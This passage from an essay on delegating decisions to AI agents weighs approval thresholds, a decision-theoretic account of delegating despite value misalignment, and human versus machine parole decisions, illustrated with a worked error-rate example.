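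Valente recognises part of this problem. He observes that people with heavy workloads and little time gain most from agents but are least able to supervise them, so he would vary the point at which an agent must ask for approval according to the user's circumstances. This is sensible for tasks that need approval, but it doesn't help with tasks in the core. For those, Carla would do better with a rule that let an agent take steps to protect her position if she could reverse them.

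*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that people routinely delegate to others whose values differ from theirs, as patients do with doctors, because the others' greater competence makes up for the difference. On this approach, whether to delegate to an AI system depends on how competent it is, how far its values differ from the user's, and how uncertain the user is about both. The paper also finds that delegating everything would require almost perfectly matched values.

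This approach explains why Carla should be able to delegate her appeal, but it leaves out every objection that would remain if the agent decided as well as she would. It would allow an agent to fill in her ballot if the agent knew enough about politics and shared her values closely enough.

The harm done by a rule against delegation is harder to accept when the person who suffers it did not choose the rule. Engin and colleagues concede that a government fails the public if it refuses to use a system that would substantially improve people's lives. Yet they would keep people in charge of parole even if a machine wrongly refused fewer prisoners. Suppose a parole board wrongly refuses 60 of every 1,000 applicants, and a machine would wrongly refuse 40 without releasing any more people who go on to commit crimes. Keeping the board would then wrongly keep 20 more of every 1,000 applicants in prison.

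A board could reduce this drawback by letting the machine grant parole but not refuse it. People would hear every case the machine recommended refusing, and would have more time for each. The arrangement would still breach the non-delegable core if releasing someone counts as using coercive power, and victims might object that nobody had considered their safety. But a prisoner whom the machine released would have little reason to complain that no person had made the decision.
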